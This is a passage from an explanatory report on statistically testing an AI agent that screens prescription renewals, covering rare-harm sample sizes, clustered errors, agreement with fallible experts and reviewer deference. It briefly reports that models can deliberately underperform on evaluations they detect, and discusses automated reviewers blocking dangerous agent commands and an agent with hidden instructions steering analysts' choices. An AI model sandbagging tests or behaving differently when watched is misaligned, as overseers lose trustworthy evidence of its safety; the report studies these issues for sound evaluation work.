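Rarer harms may not appear in the sample. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 requests, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no example of it (0.999⁵⁰⁰). In such a sample, Agent W, which approves everything, would look as safe on that harm as the best physician. Legion's two review stages in Utah cover 1,250 requests, and a sample of that size would still have a 29% chance of containing no example.

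The next table gives the number of critical cases an agent must stop, with no misses, to show a given sensitivity with 95% confidence. It also gives the average number of random requests physicians would have to review to find that many critical cases.

| Sensitivity to be shown | Critical cases needed | Random requests at 1% prevalence | Random requests at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
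| 90% | 29 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 29,900 | 299,000 |

The clinic's physicians would have to review more than half of its 10,000 requests to show a sensitivity of 95%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, they would need nearly six times as many requests as the clinic receives. So when critical cases are rare, the fourth premise is false for most random samples that an organisation could feasibly review.

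A test that allows no misses can also fail good agents. An agent with 99% sensitivity would fail the 59-case test 45% of the time. If the clinic used 124 critical cases and allowed up to two misses, it would have the same assurance, and that agent would pass 87% of the time.

*CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a way to certify agents trained by trial and error, recommends adding test runs only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves work, but the clinic has to account for the extra chances to pass that it gives the agent. A test of 93 critical cases can allow one miss and show a sensitivity of 95%. But if the clinic starts with 59 cases and extends the test to 93 only after a single miss, an agent whose sensitivity is exactly 95% will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

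### The rule of three

The same reasoning gives a shortcut for any test without failures. If an agent errs on a share *p* of cases, independently each time, its chance of making no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

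*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent misses none of n critical cases, its miss rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This approximation is called the rule of three. For 300 cases, it gives an upper limit of about 1%. The approximation is good above about 30 cases, but for five cases it gives 60%, while the exact formula gives 45%.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact formula because it works for any confidence level. At 90% confidence, the 3 becomes 2.3, and *CORE-RL* calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5%.

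Medical researchers needed such a rule because the usual formula for a margin of error fails when the sample contains no errors. The formula multiplies 1.96 by the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed error rate and *n* is the sample size. With no errors the margin is zero, so five correct stops out of five would appear to prove a sensitivity of exactly 100%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the seminal discussion of the problem in 1983, and describes later advice that emergency physicians use exact intervals or the rule of three.

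Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *n* is then the number of cases in the subgroup. A clinic that wants to show 95% sensitivity for patients who are bleeding on apixaban therefore needs 59 such patients, and its other critical cases don't count towards the total.

A clean record also depends on whether anyone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If physicians would notice only half of the agent's missed stops, finding none among *n* critical cases shows only that the miss rate is below about 6/*n*.

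In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a test that finds no harm should change someone's mind. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to do harm on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. After 520 prompts without harm, the regulator should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that probability only to 44%. Kaur compared eight sets of safety tests with this standard and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

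Kaur also shows that choosing better cases can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose an unsafe model fails a test nine times in ten and a safe one fails it once in ten. A single pass is then as strong evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 clean prompts are that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. In the clinic, a critical request is a test of this kind, because Y stops 95% of them and W stops none. Safe requests barely distinguish the two agents, since both approve nearly all of them.

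### Enriched and stratified samples

An enriched sample is a test set that deliberately contains a larger share of critical cases than ordinary work does. The clinic might take 100 critical requests from past records and add 100 safe ones. Y would stop about 95 of the critical requests and about two of the safe ones, so a far larger share of its stops would be justified than in the clinic's ordinary work.

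To predict everyday performance from such a test, the clinic has to apply each error rate to its ordinary mix of requests:

missed stops = requests × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)

needless stops = requests × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

For 10,000 requests at a prevalence of 1%, this gives 5 missed stops and 198 needless ones, close to Y's actual 5 and 195. The test also needs enough safe requests, because one more needless stop among the 100 safe requests would add 99 to the prediction. The clinic chose the mix of cases in the test, so it must get the prevalence from another source. If prevalence could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, the predicted number of missed stops varies tenfold.

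To draw a stratified sample, the clinic sorts real requests into groups, or strata, before anyone has judged them, then reviews a larger share of the requests in the strata it expects to be riskier. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 requests have a warning sign, such as a blood-thinning drug or a recent hospital stay, and these include 80 of the 100 critical requests.

| | With a warning sign | Without |
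|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Requests reviewed | 400 | 900 |
| Requests that each reviewed one represents | 2.5 | 10 |
| Critical requests in the sample | 32 | 2 |
| Missed stops in the sample | 2 | 1 |

The physicians found 34 critical requests, whereas a random sample of 1,300 would contain about 13. The agent stopped 31 of the 34, or 91%. But the sample over-represents requests with a warning sign, so the clinic has to weight the results. Each reviewed request with a warning sign represents 2.5 requests, and each one without a warning sign represents 10. By this weighting, the agent missed 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 10 = 15 of 32 × 2.5 + 2 × 10 = 100 critical requests, so its estimated sensitivity is 85%. One miss accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points lost. The estimate is still uncertain, mainly because the physicians found only two critical requests without a warning sign.

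Computer scientists use similar weights to measure how often a language model produces harmful text. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models to give harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that the alteration made 50 times as likely counted as one fiftieth of an answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

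The method works only if the altered model can produce every answer that the original can. Likewise, every kind of critical request must have some chance of entering the clinic's test, because weighting can't correct for a kind that the test could never include.

This is a particular risk when staff write the extra cases themselves or take them from textbooks, where the dangers are usually clear. In an earlier example, Y caught every obvious critical request but only 15 of 20 subtle ones. If the clinic tested Y on 59 obvious requests, Y would catch them all, and the clinic would report a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence. That figure would be correct for obvious requests, but Y would miss a quarter of the subtle ones.

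Artificial cases can also be harder than real ones, which makes an agent look worse than it is. An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, and an agent could just as well be more careful than usual. Real cases from the clinic's own records are probably the best source, although the records include only the dangers that somebody noticed.

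### Errors that come in clusters

The bounds in this section assume that every case is an independent test, but an AI agent can repeat one flaw across many similar cases. If a laboratory enters kidney results in a field that the agent doesn't read, the agent will miss every patient whose declining kidney function makes the usual dose too high. If the agent does read the field, catching 30 such patients is only slightly better evidence that it can recognise other dangers than catching one. Physicians have blind spots too, but these differ between physicians, whereas copies of the same agent have the same flaw in every clinic that uses them.

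Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample to an effective number of independent cases:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*c* − 1) × *r*)

Here *c* is the number of cases in each cluster, and *r* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. *r* is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the agent always gets the whole cluster right or wrong. Suppose an agent stops all 60 critical requests in a test, and the requests come in 12 clusters of five. If *r* is 0, the lower bound on its sensitivity is 95%. If *r* is 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 20 independent cases and the bound falls to 86%. If *r* is 1, it is equivalent to 12 cases and the bound is 78%. The clinic can't estimate *r* from a test without errors, so it has to judge how alike the cases are.

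A recent benchmark from Google shows how strongly errors cluster in current models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 of its answers are correct, four for each variant. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% on this stricter measure.

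The fall from about 97% to 86% would be much steeper if the errors were independent. Faisal reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. With independent errors, it would have got all 16 answers right in 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. Its errors were concentrated in a few families. Families with any error had an average of about 4.6 wrong answers out of 16 (16 × 0.022 / 0.076).

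Anyone who assumed independence would therefore overestimate how many families Astra fails in, and would learn less from a test with no failures than they thought. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the benchmark's confidence intervals come from resampling whole families instead of single questions, which accounts for the clustering.

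The 86% comes from a benchmark that is itself an enriched sample, so it is not an error rate for everyday work. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and an agent that reads text records may rarely face such problems. The human raters who checked the starting questions also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal.

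The benchmark shows that one correct answer is weak evidence that a model will be right next time. Angell and colleagues found a more extreme example with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small, old model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. Even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A clinic should therefore present each critical case several times and in different words, but it shouldn't count the repeats as separate cases.

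### Forecasting failures that the test did not produce

An agent that stops a dangerous request may still have come close to approving it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses of this kind to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For each test query, they measure the probability *p* that the model will produce the harmful behaviour, and convert it into a score:

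score = −log(−log *p*)

They then plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line, so Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores show how risky the worst query in 100 and the worst in 1,000 are, and the extended line forecasts how risky the worst in 100,000 would be.

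Their main experiment used queries meant to make Claude models explain how to produce 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of harm among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

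For a clinic, *p* would be the probability that the agent approves a particular critical request. If the agent stops a request nine times in ten, a single review will probably count as a success, but the clinic would want to know that the agent approves the request one time in ten. Measuring these probabilities would be useful even if the clinic never extended the line.

The forecast assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of query by chance. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes an experiment in which the most effective attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one, so the forecast was too low.

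They found the same bias with real prompts. On user messages marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They proposed training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, both artificial. But they warned that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

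Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that nobody can forecast a model's scores on rare inputs from common inputs alone if its scores on the common ones carry little information about the rare ones. An agent's near misses on requests with the wrong dose may show nothing about how it would handle a patient with internal bleeding. If such patients make up one request in 1,000, a random sample of 500 will probably contain none, and the clinic would have to search for them.

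## When the experts disagree or are wrong

In the earlier sections, we assumed that somebody knows which requests are critical. In practice, a clinic's physicians decide this, and they sometimes approve a request they should have stopped. The fifth premise is that the expert is right, and agreement measures an agent's accuracy only if that is true.

### Agreement with a fallible expert

Suppose an expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, an agent answers it correctly with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

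agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

| Expert's accuracy | Agent right 90% of the time | Agent right 95% of the time | Agent always right | Agent that copies the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 94.1% | 99% | 100% |
| 95% | 86.0% | 90.5% | 95% | 100% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 86.0% | 90% | 100% |
| 80% | 74.0% | 77.0% | 80% | 100% |

A perfect agent agrees with the expert only as often as the expert is right. If physicians decide 97% of requests correctly, a perfect agent will agree with them about 97% of the time and probably fail Legion's 98% threshold in Utah. An agent that copies every physician's decision, including the mistakes, will score 100%.

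If an agent agrees with an expert more often than the expert is right, it must share some of the expert's errors. For example, if physicians are right on 95% of requests and the agent agrees with them on 98%, both can be right on at most 95%, so both must be wrong on at least 3%.

If an agent must agree with the physicians on at least 98% of requests, its accuracy can differ from theirs by at most two percentage points. That may reassure anyone who is content with the physicians' performance, but only 1% of the clinic's requests are critical, so an agent can stay within two points and still miss every one of them. An agent that is more than two points more accurate than the physicians will always fail the 98% requirement.

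In the worked example, suppose the physician stops only 80 of the 100 critical requests and approves the other 20, along with all 9,900 safe ones. An agent that makes the same decisions has 100% agreement, though it misses 20 critical requests. An agent that stops all 100 has 99.8% agreement, and the 20 requests it correctly stopped but the physician approved are counted as needless stops. Agent W, which approves everything, rises from 99.0% to 99.2% agreement because it shares the physician's 20 mistakes.

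Better measures don't solve this problem if the clinic calculates them from the same verdicts. The agent that copies the physician has a kappa of 1, while the perfect agent has a kappa of 0.89. The copying agent's sensitivity also appears to be 100%, because the calculation includes only the 80 critical requests that the physician noticed.

### How often experts disagree

When two experts give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree on 80% of cases, their average accuracy is at most 90%. It may be much lower, since they can also both be wrong on the same case.

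A study of breast biopsies by Joann Elmore and colleagues (cited by Andrew Beck in *Progress in Medicine*, 2015) compared the diagnoses of individual pathologists, who identify disease from tissue samples, with those agreed on by a panel of experts. The pathologists matched the panel on 96% of invasive breast cancer cases but only 48% of cases of atypia, in which the cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. An agent that always gave the panel's diagnosis would therefore have matched the average pathologist on fewer than half of the atypia cases.

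Pathologists don't always agree with themselves either. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists diagnosed the same biopsies twice, six months apart. They gave the same diagnosis both times for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (an early cancer confined to the milk ducts) and 53% of cases of atypia. A clinic that tested an exact copy of one of these pathologists by its agreement with the original would conclude that the copy was unfit to diagnose atypia.

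These figures come from difficult diagnoses, and physicians probably agree more often about routine renewals. But a renewal that needs careful thought is more like atypia than invasive cancer, and an overall agreement rate can hide how often experts disagree about such cases. If 95% of cases are easy, and experts agree on 99% of the easy cases and half of the rest, they agree on 96.6% of all cases.

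Experts may also disagree about which disagreements are important. In *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer*, a Canadian study of second opinions, two medical oncologists rated how much the second opinion could have affected treatment in 80 cases. The weighted kappa was 0.36 between them and 0.20 between two radiation oncologists. Both estimates are imprecise, and the second is consistent with no agreement beyond chance. The risk scores that Utah's reviewers give to disagreements with Doctronic's agent are also expert opinions, and another physician might score the same disagreements differently.

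The choice of experts can greatly change an AI system's score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, found 13 that reported how often an AI judge agreed with experts, with rates from 66% to 96% and a median of 83%. Judges tended to do better on narrow questions than on open-ended ones. One agreed with experts 89% of the time when checking individual facts in summaries of hospital stays, while another agreed 73% of the time on mental-health counselling. The lower figure may partly reflect disagreement among the experts, since people are more likely to disagree about what makes good counselling than about whether a fact is in a patient's record.

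In one of the reviewed studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%, so its agreement rate depended on how the researchers counted. Matching at least one expert becomes easier with every expert added. If three experts each answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, an agent that also tossed a coin would match at least one of them 87.5% of the time.

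Counting an agent's answer as correct when it matches any expert's makes sense if several answers are acceptable, as when two drugs would work equally well. It is a poor test of whether the agent will stop a dangerous request. If two physicians approve a prescription renewal and a third stops it after noticing signs of bleeding, an agent that approves it would be marked correct for agreeing with the two who missed the danger, as it would be under the majority standard.

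### An automated reviewer that outperformed people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how misleading agreement can be when people make many mistakes. Anthropic develops the Claude AI models, and Claude Code is its coding agent. Users can approve the agent's commands themselves or leave this to an automated reviewer, a separate AI system that blocks commands it classifies as too risky.

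Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89%). Both stopped 137 of the commands, the automated reviewer alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped six, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

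| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated reviewer stopped it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Automated reviewer approved it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers and the automated reviewer agreed on 137 + 110 = 247 commands, or 23%. Chance agreement was 22%, so kappa is about 0.02. Judged against the testers' verdicts, the reviewer would have failed any plausible agreement threshold. Its 800 extra stops would have counted as needless, though all 800 commands were dangerous. A reviewer that approved everything would have agreed with the testers on 910 commands, or 86%.

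Most commands in ordinary work are harmless, which would make the difference hard to see in percent agreement. Suppose that 1% of commands were dangerous, and that the testers and the automated reviewer both approved every safe command and treated dangerous ones as they did in the experiment. The automated reviewer would agree with the testers 99.2% of the time, and a reviewer that approved everything would agree 99.9% of the time. Both would pass a 98% threshold, and a company that chose the higher score would choose the reviewer that blocks nothing.

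The experiment has important limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product, which it had a commercial interest in promoting. The testers worked in an artificial setting instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a developer normally would. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They also weren't security specialists, who might have caught many more of the commands.

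Every command that counted towards the result was dangerous, so a reviewer that stopped everything would have scored 100%. The automated reviewer was much better than these testers at stopping dangerous commands, but the experiment can't show how often it stops safe ones, and a company would need to know that before giving it the job.

The design does avoid the main difficulty with expert verdicts, because the researchers wrote the dangerous commands themselves and knew the right answer without asking a reviewer. If they had used the testers' approvals to decide which commands were safe, they would have labeled 910 dangerous commands safe.

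### Comparing the agent with agreement among experts

If experts often disagree with one another, it seems unfair to require an agent to agree with them 98% of the time. A human-to-human baseline replaces that fixed threshold with the rate at which experts agree with one another. Utah's officials used this baseline when they told the medical board that clinicians agree with Doctronic's agent as often as they agree among themselves.

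When errors are independent, this is a real improvement. Two experts who are each right with probability *p* agree with each other on *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of yes-or-no questions. Subtracting this from the agent's agreement with one of them gives

difference = (2*p* − 1)(*q* − *p*)

If the experts do better than a coin toss, an agent agrees with them more often than they agree with one another exactly when it is more accurate than they are. Experts who are right 90% of the time agree with one another on 82% of cases. An agent that is right 95% of the time agrees with them on 86%, and a perfect agent on 90%. Both agents would fail a gate that requires 98% agreement, but comparing them with the human baseline of 82% would correctly show that they are more accurate than the experts.

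*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) used such a baseline to assess 54 language models. The models and three trained people scored 1,994 answers by comparing each with a correct answer. The average kappa between two people was 0.80. Han and colleagues discarded models whose scores correlated poorly with the human scores, then accepted 27. Twenty-three of those agreed with people about as much as people agreed with one another.

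The other four models agreed with the people more than the people agreed with one another. Han and colleagues say this could mean that the models are more reliable, or that they oversimplify difficult judgments. The formula supports the first explanation if errors are independent, but a model that reproduced the errors most people make would also score above the baseline, so agreement rates can't show which explanation is correct.

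An AI's agreement with experts also has to be compared with experts' agreement with each other, measured the same way. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked their AI judges against the majority verdict of five scientists on 135 items each. The kappas were 0.77 to 0.84, and they note that each was within the range of kappas between pairs of scientists. But a majority verdict is usually more accurate than one scientist's, which makes it easier to agree with.

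If five experts answering yes-or-no questions are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 99% of the time. Any two of the experts agree on 82% of cases, but an agent that is right only 83% of the time would agree with the majority just as often. The agent would appear to match an individual expert despite being well below an expert's accuracy. Real experts share some errors, so the advantage of being compared with a majority is probably smaller, and the judges that Huang and colleagues used may still be as good as the scientists. A fair comparison would measure how often each scientist agrees with the majority of the others.

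### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this fairer comparison into a statistical test of whether an AI model could take the place of an annotator, a person who labels cases. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most of the examples they studied, 50 to 100 cases.

For a clinic with three physicians, the test would work as follows.

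1. Set aside one physician's verdicts.
2. On each request, compare how well the agent and this physician match the other two. If the other two both approved a request that the first physician stopped, an agent that approved it wins. If the agent and the first physician gave the same verdict, they tie.
3. Calculate the share of requests on which the agent did at least as well as the physician, and the share on which the physician did at least as well as the agent. A tie counts towards both.
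4. Test whether the agent's share is higher than the physician's share minus a margin, which allows for the lower cost of using AI.
5. Repeat this for the other physicians, with a correction for running several tests. The agent passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for people recruited online. They allow a larger margin for experts because experts cost more and are more reliable. With a large enough sample, an agent can therefore pass even if the share of cases where it does worse than an expert is nearly 20 percentage points higher than the share where it does better.

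This margin is far too wide when critical cases are rare. Suppose three flawless physicians and agent W each decide the same 100 of the clinic's requests, one of which is critical. W never stops a request, so it gets the critical one wrong but matches the physicians on the other 99. Its share is 99% and each physician's is 100%. W passes because the one-percentage-point gap is well within the margin.

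Something similar happened in Calderon and colleagues' own data, where people rating whether summaries were consistent with the original text gave the top score 89% of the time. Of the six models tested, only Mistral-v3, a small model, gave the top score about as readily. It passed that part of the test, even though its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of just 0.12 with the human ratings. Calderon and colleagues recognise the problem and propose giving more weight to cases with rare labels. They also accept that researchers should consider how serious mistakes would be when choosing the margin, and that a stricter pass mark may suit high-stakes work.

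Another of their results supports testing different kinds of cases separately. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models they tried passed the test on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, which doctors also use to recognise melanoma.

A newer version of the test avoids the failure with W. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) draws three human labels for each case, replaces one at random with the model's label, and measures how much this changes Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance. By default, the model passes if the data show that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. Three flawless physicians never disagree, so any disagreement W introduced would exceed the limit. W would fail if the sample contained a critical request, but a random sample of 100 requests has a 37% chance of containing none.

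The test is also practical because different people can label different cases. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. This rose to 95 with the best of several prompting methods for each model. The result depended mainly on the task, so passing on one kind of work is weak evidence that a model would pass on another.

One of the datasets, a collection of small photographs, came with correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the models that passed were accurate. People labelled 94% of the photographs correctly on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that a human baseline can identify accurate models on a task where people are usually right.

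A pass means less when people hardly agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when alpha among the humans was below 0.1, because the test permits a larger loss of agreement when the humans disagree more. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues similarly warn against deliberately choosing weak annotators to make a model look good.

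### Errors that everyone makes

Neither test can reveal a mistake that the model and all the humans make, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 20 of the clinic's 100 critical requests come from patients with slowly declining kidney function, and all three physicians overlook this and approve the usual dose. They agree with one another on every request. An agent that makes the same mistake agrees with them perfectly, so it meets the human baseline and passes both tests, while an agent that notices the kidney problem agrees with them less often.

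Calderon and colleagues set aside one human annotator at a time and measure how often a model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does. The model's score is the average over all the annotators. They prove that, for questions with a fixed set of answers, a model gets the highest possible score by always giving the majority's answer, even when the majority is wrong.

Experts and agents are also unlikely to make errors independently. They read the same records and follow the same guidelines, so a laboratory result missing from a record can mislead both. An agent that learned from physicians' past decisions may have learned their mistakes as well.

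Replacing some of the experts with AI systems may not help. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* warns that a judge from the same family of models as the system it evaluates may have the same gaps in its knowledge. It may then give high marks to answers with errors that neither model can recognise. The clinic might take the two systems' agreement as independent confirmation.

An agent that made exactly the same decisions as the physicians, including their mistakes, would leave patients no worse off than before. But the clinic can't use agreement to confirm that an agent is equally safe on the critical requests that physicians overlook, because agreement doesn't measure whether a decision was right. The rule also gives developers a reason to preserve the physicians' blind spots, since an agent that corrected them would score lower.

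### What the FDA advises when no reference standard exists

Regulators of medical tests have dealt with this problem for decades. A company with a new test for an infection often has to compare it with an older test that is sometimes wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives the agency's recommendations for this situation. The guidance isn't binding and concerns diagnostic tests, but its reasoning applies equally to an agent that sorts requests into dangerous and safe.

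What a company should report about a diagnostic test depends on whether it compared the test with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. If it did, it can report sensitivity and specificity. Otherwise, it should report positive and negative percent agreement, which are the rates at which the test agrees with the other method on the cases that method called positive and negative, respectively.

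The arithmetic is the same as for sensitivity and specificity, but the different names avoid implying that the expert is always right. Positive percent agreement is the share of requests the expert stopped that the agent also stopped. It equals sensitivity only if the expert stopped exactly the critical requests. The rough figures of 75% and 88% calculated earlier for Doctronic's agent are agreement rates, since the calculation took the physician's verdict as correct. The FDA guidance also points out that two tests can agree and both be wrong.

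A regulator that followed this advice could still use agreement with physicians, but it would report two rates instead of one and wouldn't describe either as accuracy. To make claims about safety, it would need a better source of correct answers, which can take a lot of work to produce. For *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, three experienced pathologists each read 240 breast biopsy slides independently, then held several meetings to agree on a diagnosis for every slide. A panel like this can still miss errors that all its members make, but it will catch errors that only one of them makes.

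### Why rechecking only the disagreements is misleading

A panel is expensive, so organisations often accept the shared answer when the agent and the expert agree, and ask another expert to decide the remaining cases. Statisticians call this discrepant resolution. It seems efficient because somebody must have made a mistake in each disagreement.

The FDA guidance lists using results revised in this way as a statistically inappropriate practice. According to *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, a trade-press report in The Gray Sheet on an earlier draft, the agency considered discrepant resolution alone inadequate for estimating a new test's value when the existing standard is imperfect.

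When a second expert reviews only the cases where the agent and the first expert disagreed, as in Utah's Doctronic pilot, the review can only raise the agent's score. A second expert who decided by tossing a coin would side with the agent in about half of those cases, raising an agreement rate of 85% to about 92.5%.

In the pilot, the second review raised agreement on recommended renewals from 91% to 97%, but settling the questioned renewals by coin toss would have raised it to about 95.5%, so most of the rise would have happened even if the second review had been worthless. The second physician sided with the agent on about two thirds of the questioned renewals, which is some evidence in the agent's favour, though the agent's recommendation may have influenced that physician.

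Discrepant resolution also leaves shared errors hidden. Suppose the clinic's physician and an agent both stop the same 80 of 100 critical requests and approve the other 20. The agent also stops 100 safe requests that the physician approves. A flawless second physician reviews only these 100 disagreements and finds that all the requests were safe. The clinic then reports that the agent stopped every known critical request, although the agent missed one in five.

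To find the other 20, the clinic has to recheck some of the 9,820 requests that both approved. A random sample of 500 would contain one of the 20 on average. If the second physician found one and the clinic weighted the sample to represent all 9,820, the agent's estimated sensitivity would fall from 100% to 80%. But about one time in three, the sample would contain none of the 20, and the clinic would still believe that the agent had missed nothing. If the missed requests had warning signs, a stratified sample that included more requests with those signs would be more likely to find them.

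## When reviewers defer to the agent or change their standards

Rechecking a case helps only if the reviewer judges it independently. The sixth premise is that experts do this and apply the same standard from month to month. If physicians defer to the agent, or slowly become stricter or more lenient, the agreement rate can change while the agent's decisions stay the same.

### Blind agreement, approval and absence of complaint

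Organisations use "agreement" for three different measurements. In blind agreement, a physician decides a request without seeing the agent's verdict, and someone compares the two afterwards. In approval, the physician sees the agent's proposal and accepts or rejects it. Absence of complaint means only that nobody objected after the agent acted.

Agreement compares two independent judgements only when the reviewer decides without seeing the agent's answer. A physician who approves a proposal may have reached the same conclusion, found it acceptable without preferring it, or barely looked at it. Cursory review would also explain why most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers let dangerous commands through.

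Physicians in Utah's Doctronic pilot reviewed the agent's recommendations and said whether they agreed, so the published results appear to measure approval. The physicians objected to some of the agent's decisions, but the results don't show how many of their other verdicts would have been different if they had decided before seeing its recommendations.

A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence, because often nobody has checked the agent's work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

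People who do look at the result may not realise that it could have been better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, volunteers described what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents negotiated for them. Some agents ran on Opus and others on Haiku, a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with Haiku agents got clearly worse prices but rated their deals about as fair as people with Opus agents did (4.06 against 4.05). Of 28 people who used both, 11 preferred the round where Haiku represented them. A patient who starts to bleed three weeks after a renewal may likewise never connect the bleeding with the agent's decision.

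### A randomised trial with 50 analysts

Researchers can measure how far experts follow an agent by controlling what the agent recommends. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), they wanted to test the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves.

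Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions about the analysis, each with two defensible options, and then recommend expanding the programme or ending it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options. For example, the analysts could measure success by crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could weight farms by production or count each farm equally.

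For each decision, a coin flip settled which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

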